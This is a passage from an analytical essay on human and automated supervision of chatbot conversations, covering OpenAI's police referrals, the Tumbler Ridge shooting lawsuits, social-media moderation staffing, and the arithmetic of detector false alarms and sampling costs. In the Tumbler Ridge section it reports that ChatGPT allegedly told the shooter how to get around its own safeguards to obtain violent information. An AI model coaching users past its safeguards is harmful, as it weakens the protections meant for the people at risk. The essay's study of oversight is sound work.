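It is much harder to tell whether the referrals were useful. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say which countries received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. Lower thresholds, better detection and growth in use could all have contributed to the rise. A higher count doesn't show that the referrals helped anyone, since a company could produce a far higher one by reporting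 every user who wrote about guns.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories to support this. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore arrested in June, so his referral probably isn't among the 200.

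The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, it is a serious weakness in the referral. A threat typed in answer to a chatbot's suggestion, or as part of a story the user and the chatbot are writing together, can look different from an unprompted one. OpenAI may turn out to have prevented a killing, but the accusation has not been proven so far.

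More evidence should come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that updates will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised data and anonymised examples but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to particular metrics, so the company will decide what counts as a meaningful finding. The number of referrals would be of little use without the number of cases reviewers dismissed and an estimate of the threats nobody flagged.

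### What the software caught and missed at Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best-documented test of OpenAI's process, although many of the details come from people who are suing the company. The first stage worked. According to one of the lawsuits Bond describes, the software flagged Van Rootselaar's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the attack. People reading conversations at random would almost certainly have missed the account, so to that extent the case supports the companies.

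The software then failed to recognise the same person on a second account. About two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company already had a system for detecting banned users who return (O'Leary, 2026).

The government of British Columbia alleges that OpenAI had the user's name, email and IP addresses and approximate location for both accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. If the details matched, a fairly simple comparison could have linked the accounts. But a banned user can sign up with a new email address and a false name, and many people can share an IP address, so such checks will always miss some people and wrongly flag others.

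OpenAI argues that the conversations gave little warning of the attack. In a November 2026 court filing, it said Van Rootselaar went from averaging about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026).

They make it less likely that a better monitor would have found a plan to attack that school. They are a weaker excuse for missing the danger altogether, because OpenAI's current criteria don't require a user to name a target. According to Global News, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards to get information about violent scenarios. A monitor ought to flag a request like that, whatever the user is planning.

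On 3 December 2026 Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs with only narrow redactions, such as advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Researchers may soon be able to compare what the user wrote with what the company did about it, which companies rarely allow.

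### The reviewers' judgement

The people who read the flagged chats may well have judged them correctly. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that the plaintiffs allege two of these reviewers thought Van Rootselaar might really hurt people and advised telling the authorities in Canada. O'Leary's letter describes only the company's conclusion that it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. Both accounts could be true, since a company can reach a different conclusion from its reviewers.

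If the allegation is true, it answers part of Green's argument about false assurance, because these reviewers did not defer to software or let a case pass without scrutiny. But one correct warning is weak evidence of good judgement. Investigators who recommended calling the police about every alarming user would also have been right about Van Rootselaar, but many of their other recommendations would have been mistaken.

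Mint reports that OpenAI staff met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and decide when to call the police. One involved a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting, and whom OpenAI had reported. Staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates in sessions that lasted hours. He had uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to report him, and as far as employees know, he has not committed any violence.

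Based on these descriptions, the Texas chats were at least as alarming as Van Rootselaar's, since they identified a school. Reporting the Texas user might have prevented something, or it might have sent armed police to the home of a boy with a disturbing fantasy. A single outcome, whether a disaster or nothing at all, can't show whether the decision or the threshold behind it was right. Judging the threshold would take hundreds of similar cases with known outcomes, and only the companies have them.

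### A threshold that changed too late

In June 2025 OpenAI's test required planning to be both credible and imminent. Requiring imminence makes sense for an emergency call, since the police can do little about an attack with no date. But it is a poor test for someone who describes shootings for several days without saying when or where, because a person can be dangerous for months before making a plan.

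OpenAI has since loosened the test. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the June 2025 account today, it would refer the account to the police under the new protocol. This comes close to admitting that the old threshold was wrong, though companies often revise a rule after a disaster without accepting that the old one was unreasonable.

The timing is more troubling than the change itself. In her letter of 26 February 2026, O'Leary dated the work with outside experts on new criteria to "several months" earlier, so before the attack. OpenAI seems to have been revising its standard while the banned account was still in its records. If it had also applied the looser criteria to old cases, it might have found Van Rootselaar in time.

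*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Automated monitoring is well suited to this because a company that changes its criteria can apply the new ones to stored cases at little cost and give people only the cases where the result has changed. If it relied on reviewers alone, it would have to pay them to repeat the whole year's work.

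### Who could call the police

OpenAI's reviewers could recommend calling the police but could not make that decision themselves. The lawsuits Bond describes also allege that Altman and the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, approve decisions on referrals. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiffs think it is true but can't yet prove it.

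Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it absolutely false that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and says that politics and public relations played no part. He says the investigations team and the legal department both report to him. On his account, management still made the decision, but it was made by managers whose job includes deciding such cases, which is a normal way to run a company.

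Senior staff can have good reasons to overrule a reviewer. They see more cases and can apply one standard to all, and a reviewer who has spent a week reading violent fantasies may overestimate the danger. But senior staff also have more reason to worry about bad publicity and losing users. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems are the people who make money from them. Marple now helps run a non-profit that studies AI risks, and wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

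Automated monitoring can't solve this problem. Better software would have brought the same conversations to the same managers, perhaps a few days earlier.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone

OpenAI now faces 41 lawsuits over the shooting, from survivors, victims' families, the local school district and the province of British Columbia. The province wants the company to pay for costs that include a new school, and says one call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. A call could have prevented it, but nobody knows what the police would have found in the summer of 2025 or what they could lawfully have done.

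OpenAI's main defence is that it had no duty to call. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent under which psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that ChatGPT is a service, so the law on defective products doesn't apply. Corley is due to hear arguments on 17 December about whether the cases belong in California or British Columbia.

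If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, every step it takes after a flag will remain voluntary unless a legislature intervenes. Tom's Hardware notes that the company's privacy policy already allowed it to give user data to the authorities to protect the public, but left the choice to the company. OpenAI could raise its threshold again next year, or cut the team that investigates threats.

A win for the plaintiffs could also discourage companies from monitoring. Much of the case depends on what OpenAI knew, which it learned by flagging the account and asking people to read it. If a company can be liable for threats its staff have read but not for threats it never looked for, it will have a reason to look for fewer. A duty to monitor as well as to warn would remove that incentive, but legal limits on reading private chats would restrict it.

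### Fewer moderators at TikTok

Social media companies have used automated monitoring for longer than chatbot companies and publish more about it. TikTok had 6,354 people moderating content for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%. TikTok reported that its monthly users in Europe, including some countries outside the EU, grew from 175 million in 2024 to 200 million in 2025. If use within the EU grew at the same pace, each moderator now covers nearly twice as many users.

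Software has taken over much of content moderation. TikTok said in 2025 that automation identified and took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. Its moderators in Berlin went on strike that year over plans to replace their team with AI and contractors.

The drop may partly reflect a change in counting, because the EU introduced a standard template for these reports between the two dates. Even if the drop is entirely real, it does not prove that TikTok has become less safe, because the remaining moderators might be catching as much as before if the software has taken over only easy cases. The automated share of 85% doesn't show whether this has happened, since it would rise if the software improved or if TikTok dismissed the people who used to find the other 15%.

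### Why accurate removals can hide missed harm

Companies often defend their software by citing the share of its removals that were correct, which doesn't show how much harmful content it missed. Suppose users upload 10,000 harmful videos in a day, and the software removes 5,000 videos, of which 4,950 are harmful and 50 are innocent. About 99% of its removals are correct, but it misses 5,050 harmful videos, more than half of the total. The company could raise that percentage by removing only the most obvious cases, but the software would then miss more harmful videos.

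Companies may also count a removal as correct unless the user wins an appeal. Many people don't appeal, so this method makes the software look more accurate than it is.

Figures from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how the two kinds of error can move in opposite directions. After Meta narrowed its automated enforcement in early 2025 to focus on more serious violations, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States. Over the same period, its estimate of the share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. The rise was small, and Meta had chosen to remove less, but anyone tracking only enforcement mistakes would have seen only an improvement.

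Meta could detect that rise because it has people label a random sample of what users see, including posts that the software did not flag. A chatbot company could check a sample of unflagged conversations in the same way. This would work for common problems, such as bad advice on medicines, but it would work badly for rare ones, such as planned killings. If one conversation in a million contains a real threat, a sample of 100,000 will probably contain none.

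For rare dangers, a company or an outside tester has to create the test cases. Common Sense Media did this with its made-up teenage accounts, and Geo News reports that alerts reached parents only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. OpenAI disputes the test, but if the pattern is real, the software may be reacting to accumulated evidence and missing a child whose crisis begins suddenly.

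### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

Meta claims that its AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers, but its employees have described errors that followed staff cuts.

The claim is plausible, since AI has become much better at reading text and images, and tired people working through a queue make many mistakes. But a 13% improvement is modest, and a company can easily end up with more mistakes in total if it uses the AI to make more decisions. If reviewers make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, the AI would make 87, but it would make about 104 in 1,200 decisions.

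Meta and its employees could both be right. Software may do better on the average post but still misjudge some slang, satire or threats in a language it handles badly, and a company most needs experienced staff for those posts.

YouTube switched rapidly to automation in 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers away from work. It removed about 11 million videos from April to June, roughly twice the usual number, and about half of the appeals succeeded, compared with under a quarter before. YouTube then brought back more human reviewers. Its software was far weaker than today's, so these numbers are a poor guide to what would happen now. But the company noticed the problem because users complained and people reviewed the complaints.

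### One answer to twenty reports

Users and outsiders can report some of the problems the software misses, but this helps only if the company pays attention to their reports. OpenAI says it aims to review reports as quickly as possible, and will tell the person who made one whether it took action "as appropriate". When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, tested this by reporting harmful output from ChatGPT, OpenAI answered 1 of the 20 reports.

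Twenty reports is a small sample, and OpenAI may have read the others and fixed something without replying. But people outside the company can't distinguish that from being ignored, and someone who reports a threat and hears nothing doesn't know whether to call the police instead. Reports also cost a company much less than general monitoring, since a person has already found the problem and explained it. If a company can't answer them, there is some reason to doubt its assurances about the rest of the queue.

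Appeals serve a similar function for people the software wrongly accuses. OpenAI lets banned users appeal by email or through its support service, and says it reviews appeals about violence bans to confirm the outcome. If a chatbot company published how many appeals it received and upheld, outsiders could roughly estimate its false alarms, but not the threats it missed.

All of this work still needs people. NIST, the American standards agency, identified scaling human-driven monitoring as a challenge in its 2026 work on monitoring deployed AI systems. Automation reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone has to check the monitor each time the company changes its model or adds a feature. A company that cuts its reviewers as its software improves may have too few left to notice when the software gets worse.

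### Privacy and false accusations

Real threats are so rare that almost any increase in flagging adds many more innocent people than dangerous ones. If companies responded to Tumbler Ridge in the obvious way, by flagging more conversations and calling the police more often, strangers would read the private conversations of those innocent people, and the police would visit some of them.

A false accusation can survive human review. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a doctor's appointment. Google's software flagged the photographs as abuse, and Google reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account, The New York Times reported in 2022. The software had correctly recognised a naked child, but the mistake was about why the picture was taken, which is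 the kind of context human review is supposed to supply.

OpenAI responds to privacy concerns by saying that its safety reviewers have limited access to user data, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. It cites its experts and criteria in response to concerns about false accusations. It now makes over 25 times as many referrals as before, so it must either worry less than it used to about the distress that police visits cause or have found ways to reduce that distress.

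OpenAI's privacy argument would be stronger if the company kept human readers away from ordinary chats. International Business Times describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into Project Lily, under which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read extracts from real conversations and rate possible replies. The work is meant to improve ChatGPT's style, for instance by reducing flattery and emoji use. Each extract comes with a summary of the user's past interactions, which sometimes includes their location.

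OpenAI says a filter removes names, addresses and similar details before contractors see the chats, but accepts that the filter can miss unusual ones. The contractors don't see usernames. After the story came out, the company also pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to improve the model. These safeguards make Project Lily less intrusive than a threat investigation, in which the company has to know who the user is. But a company that lets contractors read private chats to cut down on emojis can't easily object in principle to letting trained staff read a similar sample for signs of danger.

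Users also have less legal protection than they may assume. OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, as one reason to keep Van Rootselaar's logs sealed. According to CityNews, Corley found that the company had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. Other courts may disagree, and the case is unusual because the chats belonged to a killer who had died. Still, anything a company stores for its monitors to read could end up in court.

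Companies can reduce the harm of a false alarm by doing something milder than calling the police. ChatGPT can direct a user to a local crisis line, and in April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. A company can reasonably message a user's sister on weaker evidence than it would need to call the police, because a mistake would cause embarrassment rather than the possible danger of a police raid.

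## What supervision costs and how much is enough

Chatbot companies rarely publish what they spend on supervision, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations a day, and one in 10,000 is serious, meaning that a person who read it would have good reason to act, perhaps because the user is planning a suicide or an attack. The service then has 5,000 serious conversations a day and 49,995,000 harmless ones. Suppose also that each of its reviewers has six productive hours a day.

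### From 278,000 reviewers to 132

Reading every conversation, at two minutes each, would take about 278,000 reviewers working every day. Each would read 180 conversations a day and find a serious one about once in 56 working days, so most would probably stop expecting to find any.

Now suppose a detector, meaning software that flags conversations, screens everything first. If it catches 90% of the serious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, reviewers receive roughly 54,500 cases a day, of which 4,500 are serious and about 50,000 are false alarms. Flagged cases deserve a closer look, so reviewers spend five minutes on each, which takes about 757 people. Only about 8% of the cases are serious, because there are so many harmless conversations that even a 0.1% error rate produces about eleven false alarms for every real case.

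If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.01% and the detector still catches 90% of serious cases, reviewers receive about 9,500 cases a day. Nearly half are serious, and about 132 people can read them all. The general formula is:

reviewers = conversations × (share serious × share caught + share harmless × false positive rate) × minutes per case ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

When serious cases are this rare, the number of reviewers needed depends mostly on the false positive rate. A detector with no false alarms would need only 63 reviewers, so nearly 700 of the first detector's 757 reviewers handle its false alarms. Two services with the same users could find the same serious cases, one with 757 reviewers and the other with 132. This makes a ratio of staff to use, like Waymo's one agent for every 43 cars, hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

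Both would also miss the same 500 serious conversations a day, because the detector never flags them. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't catch them unless the company also set the detector to flag more conversations.

### How good real detectors are

A false positive rate of 0.1% is a demanding assumption. In *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026), a scam detector wrongly flagged 2.7% of ordinary dialogues. It also flagged 6.6% (5 of 76) of the harmless conversations designed to resemble scams.

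*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on crises, from an audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker. Clinicians read a random 600 of these conversations without seeing an AI judge's verdicts on them, and found signs of suicide risk or self-harm in 6. The AI judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594, a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

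More than half of the judge's flags were therefore correct, compared with 8% in the hypothetical service, because 1% of Ash's conversations were serious, compared with 0.01% in the hypothetical service. With the judge's false positive rate of 0.8%, only about one flag in 90 would be correct in the hypothetical service. The judge might do better on a general chatbot, where few harmless conversations sound like a crisis.

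The table shows how many staff the hypothetical service would need at each of these rates if the detector always caught 90% of serious cases and reviewers spent five minutes on each flag.

| False positive rate | Flagged cases a day | Share that are serious | Reviewers at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 47% | 132 |
| 0.1% | 54,500 | 8% | 757 |
| 0.8% | 404,000 | 1% | 5,600 |
| 2.7% | 1,354,000 | 0.3% | 18,800 |

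Companies can make a detector look better by choosing what to report. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors of psychological risk on chats from people who showed signs of delusion. Depending on the detector, 65.6% to 96.6% of flags were correct. Risky replies are common in such chats, which makes it easier for a high share of flags to be correct. If half the cases in a test are serious and a detector catches 90% of them, 96.6% of its flags can be correct even though it wrongly flags 3% of harmless cases. On the hypothetical service, that would mean 1.5 million false alarms a day.

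Even when a filter has a low false positive rate, most of its flags can be wrong. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used keyword lists to look for users abusing chatbots. The list for hateful messages flagged about one message in 10,000, so its false positive rate was low, but 1.3% of its flags were correct. A regulator would need to know the false positive rate, the miss rate and how common serious cases are on the service.

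Staff shortages can also determine how sensitive the detector is. Stamatis and colleagues ran their judge four times on each conversation. In the first batch of 10,000, clinicians reviewed every conversation it flagged at least once, unless Ash's own safety classifier had already caught it. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags for the second batch. The share of reviewed conversations that were really about suicide or self-harm rose from 16% to 51%.

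The change was probably reasonable, because the clinicians had found no failures among the conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice. If a company made the same change without checking, the number of people in danger it missed would depend on its staffing budget.

### A sample of 30,000 conversations

Finding faults in the system takes far fewer people than handling cases. Suppose the company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines. Reviewers read n conversations chosen at random and find no dangerous advice. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one random conversation is free of failures is 1 − p, and the chance that all n are is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

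(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. Drug companies also use it for side effects that did not appear in trials (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*).

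To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company must review about 30,000 conversations and find no failures. At two minutes each, eight reviewers could read them in a month. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of users, so a service a hundred times larger would need a sample of the same size. The staff who handle flagged cases, by contrast, would have to grow from 757 to about 75,700.

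Sampling costs more when the company has to check more things separately. A sample with no failures in English is weak evidence about how the system performs in Estonian. Separate samples for each of the EU's 24 official languages would require 720,000 conversations, about a year's work for 18 people, and the company would need new samples when it replaced the model. Companies may settle for much smaller samples. In *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), 28 annotators reviewed 1,173 conversations before the wider release of an AI assistant. Finding no failures in a sample of that size would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 390.

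The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(n × r). Reviewers who catch 80% of failures would need to read 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000, and those who catch half would need to read 60,000. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right only about a fifth of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. At that rate, reviewers would need to read 150,000 conversations.

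Reviewers can also report failures that didn't happen. If they wrongly reported one harmless conversation in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 apparent failures even if the chatbot were perfect. A second person could recheck each one, or the company could adjust for both missed failures and false reports. Scientists who test whether a region is free of a disease routinely make this adjustment, and *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula for it.

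### Why a clean sample can hide missed emergencies

The 3/n rule puts an upper bound on the share of all conversations that go wrong, which can be very different from the share of emergencies that go wrong. Ash gave crisis resources in all 6 of the serious conversations among the random 600, so Stamatis and colleagues put the failure rate below 0.5% of all conversations. But six successes are weak evidence about emergencies, because a chatbot that failed in 39% of them would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

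The problem is worse in the hypothetical service, where only one conversation in 10,000 is serious and a random sample of 30,000 would contain about three serious ones. The company could truthfully report a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 even if its detector missed every serious conversation and helped nobody.

To show that the detector misses less than 10% of serious cases, the company would need about 30 serious cases, all caught by the detector. It would have to read roughly 300,000 random conversations to find that many. To show a miss rate below 1%, it would have to read about 3 million.

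A cheaper method is to concentrate review where serious cases are most likely. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes risk-based sampling, in which inspectors test more of the animals most likely to be infected. A chatbot company could similarly take extra samples from conversations that its detector almost flagged. It should still sample some of the rest, because the detector may give a very low score to a kind of dangerous conversation it fails to recognize.

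### When another review is worth the cost

A company should review another case as long as p × s × H is greater than the cost of the review, where p is the chance that the case is serious, s is the chance that reviewing a serious case changes the outcome, and H is the harm averted by that change.

Reviewers' wages provide an estimate of what supervision costs. The median American content moderator earns $20.44 an hour before benefits, according to Payscale's *Average Content Moderator Hourly Pay* (2026). Judging threats and suicidal messages takes more skill than most moderation, so a higher figure is safer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) assumes $40 an hour, including benefits, for experienced staff who check welfare claims. At that rate, an eight-hour day costs $320. If six of those hours are productive, a reviewer can complete 72 five-minute reviews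 at about $4.44 each.

The other values are much less certain. Suppose one serious case in 1,000 would otherwise end in a death, and a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, somewhat less than American agencies typically use. H is then $10,000. If review changes the outcome in 5% of serious cases, s × H is $500.

With the 0.1% detector, an average flagged case has about an 8% chance of being serious, so reviewing it is worth about $41, nine times what it costs. A random conversation has a 0.01% chance of being serious, so reading it is worth 5 cents, but even two minutes of reading costs $1.78. On these assumptions, the company should keep reviewing flagged cases until the chance that the next one is serious falls below about 0.9%.

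The average review can be worth its cost even when many reviews are not. Suppose the company makes the detector more sensitive, so that it catches 95% of serious cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. About 0.94% of flagged cases are then serious, so the average review is still just worth its cost. But only 250 of the 450,000 cases added each day are serious, so each extra review is worth an average of 28 cents. The company would do better to spend the money for those extra reviews on improving the detector.

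*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for an AI model that checked figures in AI-written drafts. Checking all nine lines of a draft took 27 minutes, and a missed error meant ten hours lost, so full checking saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. That case is simpler because finding an error there is enough to prevent the loss.

The value of reviewing a flagged chatbot conversation depends on how often review changes the outcome. If it does so in only 0.5% of serious cases, reviewing the average flagged case is worth about $4.13, which is too little to justify reading it. Nobody has published a good estimate of this share for any large chatbot. It depends partly on managers, since OpenAI's staff read Van Rootselaar's conversations and the outcome didn't change. A company whose managers reject most of its reviewers' warnings could make each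 review more valuable, without hiring anyone, by changing how it decides which warnings to act on.

### Harms that are hard to price

Many people object to putting a dollar value on a suicide, and the figure is partly a guess. A regulator can avoid needing one by calculating the cost of each outcome changed. Dividing $4.44 by the 8% chance that a case is serious and the 5% chance that review helps gives about $1,080. The regulator then has to decide only whether changing the outcome of a serious case is worth more than that, which is much easier than pricing a life. Reading conversations at random would cost about $356,000 for each outcome changed.

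Neither version works well for harm that builds up slowly. A user who becomes deluded over three months may never have a conversation that is serious by itself. Reviewing the user's whole history could help a great deal even when reviewing any one conversation might change nothing. The company would then have to count users instead of conversations, and allow much more than five minutes for each user.

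### Costs that wages leave out

With the 0.1% detector, reviewers would open about 50,000 harmless conversations every day. Some people would mind this very much. International Business Times reports that several of the users whose chats OpenAI's contractors read had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation confidential. If each unnecessary reading did $10 of harm to the user's privacy, the company should review only cases with at least a 2.8% chance of being serious, instead of 0.9%. The $10 is arbitrary, but leaving privacy out of the calculation assumes that these readings do it no harm.

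Mistakes by reviewers do more harm. If they reported one in every 1,000 false alarms to the police, officers would visit about 50 innocent people a day.

Even a slight shortage of staff causes delays. If 700 reviewers come to work instead of 757, about 4,100 cases wait until the next day, including some 340 serious ones. If the shortage continues, the backlog grows by that much every day. Flags also arrive unevenly. The average hour brings about 2,270, enough to occupy 190 people, but an hour with twice as many requires 380. To respond quickly, a service therefore has to pay some people to wait. Keeping 757 people at work seven days a week also requires about 1,060 on the payroll, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

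The work can also harm the reviewers. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. Contract workers often lack adequate health benefits, according to *When Testing AI Tests Us*. It also cites a study in which moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed. The services may still help, because the most distressed people may be the most likely to use them.

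The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) calls for higher pay, targets that moderators can question, and better access to mental health support. Some improvements are easy to price. If the hypothetical company cut each reviewer's reading time from six hours a day to four, it would need about 1,135 reviewers at work instead of 757, and its annual wage bill would rise from $88 million to $133 million.

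Companies can also save money by rushing reviews, which makes them worse. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that content moderators often have only 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. At 20 seconds a case, about 50 people could get through all 54,500 flags, and the company could still report that a person had reviewed every one.

### What companies spend

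Companies' own totals are a poor guide to what supervision costs. Facebook said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them (Wagner, 2021, *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*). In October 2024 a policy chief at Meta, Facebook's parent company, told Canadian politicians that the total since 2016 was more than $50 billion (openparliament.ca, 2024). In 2026 Meta gave the Philippine government a lower figure, over $30 billion, for the past decade (The Global Filipino Magazine, *Meta tells Philippine gov’t it has 40,000 people and $30B fighting misinformation*).

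Meta phrased both of the later figures as minimums, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but a company that has spent $50 billion has little reason to claim only $30 billion. Meta may be counting different things. All three times, it gave a staff figure of about 40,000, which doesn't separate reviewers from engineers or security guards.

The hypothetical service's 757 reviewers are about a fifth as many as the 3,738 people who moderate TikTok for the EU. OpenAI already pays hundreds of contractors to read chats for Project Lily. According to International Business Times, they summarise what each user wanted and score several possible replies from one to seven. This probably takes minutes per conversation. If OpenAI can afford this to improve ChatGPT's style, it can presumably afford a similar number of people to read threats, although they would need more training and higher pay.

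People have to review a much larger share of an AI system's professional work than of the conversations in the hypothetical chat service, where they read about one in 900. In the test of medical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, people had to review between a fifth and two-thirds of the cases for most of the systems that reached the 76% reliability target. The share was this high because the AI systems got between 24% and 34% of the audits wrong.

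The test also suggests that the last improvements in reliability require the most human review. To reach just 85% reliability, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. If a regulator demanded 95%, these reviewers couldn't meet the requirement.

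Food benefits in the United States show how a penalty can change what an organisation is willing to spend. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of their payments wrong, measured by value, must pay part of the cost of the benefits. Chohlas-Wood used official audit data to simulate staff checking claims before payment. The checks typically cost about seven times as much when a statistical model only picked out risky claims as when AI also pointed to a specific possible error. Using both brought 26 of the 27 affected jurisdictions below 6% in the simulation, generally for much less than the smallest penalty.

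These savings depend heavily on assumptions, including that 80% of the AI's flags would be correct, and the study leaves out the cost of building the software. The District of Columbia was the exception. It stayed above 6% at every budget in the simulation, partly because the AI missed some errors and nobody searched the flagged claims for other errors.

### Whether adequate supervision is unaffordable

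Companies are right that they can't afford to have people read every conversation. At $40 an hour, reviewers would cost the hypothetical service about $32 billion a year, or $649 for each user who has one conversation a day, which is more than any free chatbot could sustain.

Reviewing flagged cases is far cheaper. The 757 reviewers would cost about $88 million a year, which is half a cent per conversation, or $1.77 a year for the same daily user. Managers, training and the detector itself would add to this. If the detector cost a tenth of a cent per conversation, it would add $18 million a year. Even if these extras tripled the total, the service would pay about $5 a year for each daily user.

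The claim is more plausible when detectors are poor. With a false positive rate of 2.7%, the reviewers would cost $2.2 billion a year, or $44 for each daily user. Some harms may be so hard to recognise that no company can get a much lower rate. But if a rival's detector raises a tenth as many false alarms about the same harm, a company's high costs mostly show that it needs a better detector.

Small services have a stronger case than large ones for reviewing a smaller sample. A chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day would have to read every conversation for a month to collect a clean sample of 30,000. This would cost about $53,000, or 15 cents for each conversation it handled that year. For the service with 50 million conversations a day, the same sample would cost almost nothing per conversation. A small company could reasonably settle for a sample of 3,000 and a weaker guarantee, but a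 very large one couldn't justify that by the cost.

Critics of the companies reply that a service that can't afford adequate supervision should be smaller or narrower. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) supports part of this argument. It argues that hiring reviewers and improving models don't limit how fast supervision work grows, because a better model may attract more use. It proposes capping the work that reviewers receive in each period and charging those who want to exceed their share.

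A cap like this suits an office that receives applications, because it can turn some away. On a chatbot, a cap on flagged cases alone would leave cases involving people in danger unread once reviewers reached the day's limit. The company would have to limit use of the chatbot instead.

Making a service smaller doesn't necessarily make supervision affordable. Halving the number of users halves the number of flags but also roughly halves income, so a company that loses money on each conversation will still do so. Shrinking helps mainly when the company can't find enough qualified people, such as crisis counsellors who speak a particular language.

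Limiting what a service can be used for can help more. If violent role-play made up 1% of the hypothetical service's conversations but caused half of its false alarms, removing it would cut the number of reviewers needed from 757 to about 410.

But users also lose something when a company narrows its service. Only 6.9% of people with mental health disorders worldwide receive effective treatment, according to figures that Stamatis and colleagues cite, and the median wait for an American psychiatrist is 43 to 67 days. If a chatbot stopped discussing depression to save on reviewers, some users would have nobody else to talk to and others would move to a chatbot with no supervision at all. The demand to narrow the service is therefore much easier to defend for violent role-play than for conversations about depression, even if both need the same number of reviewers.

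## Whether duties should follow user numbers or severity of harm

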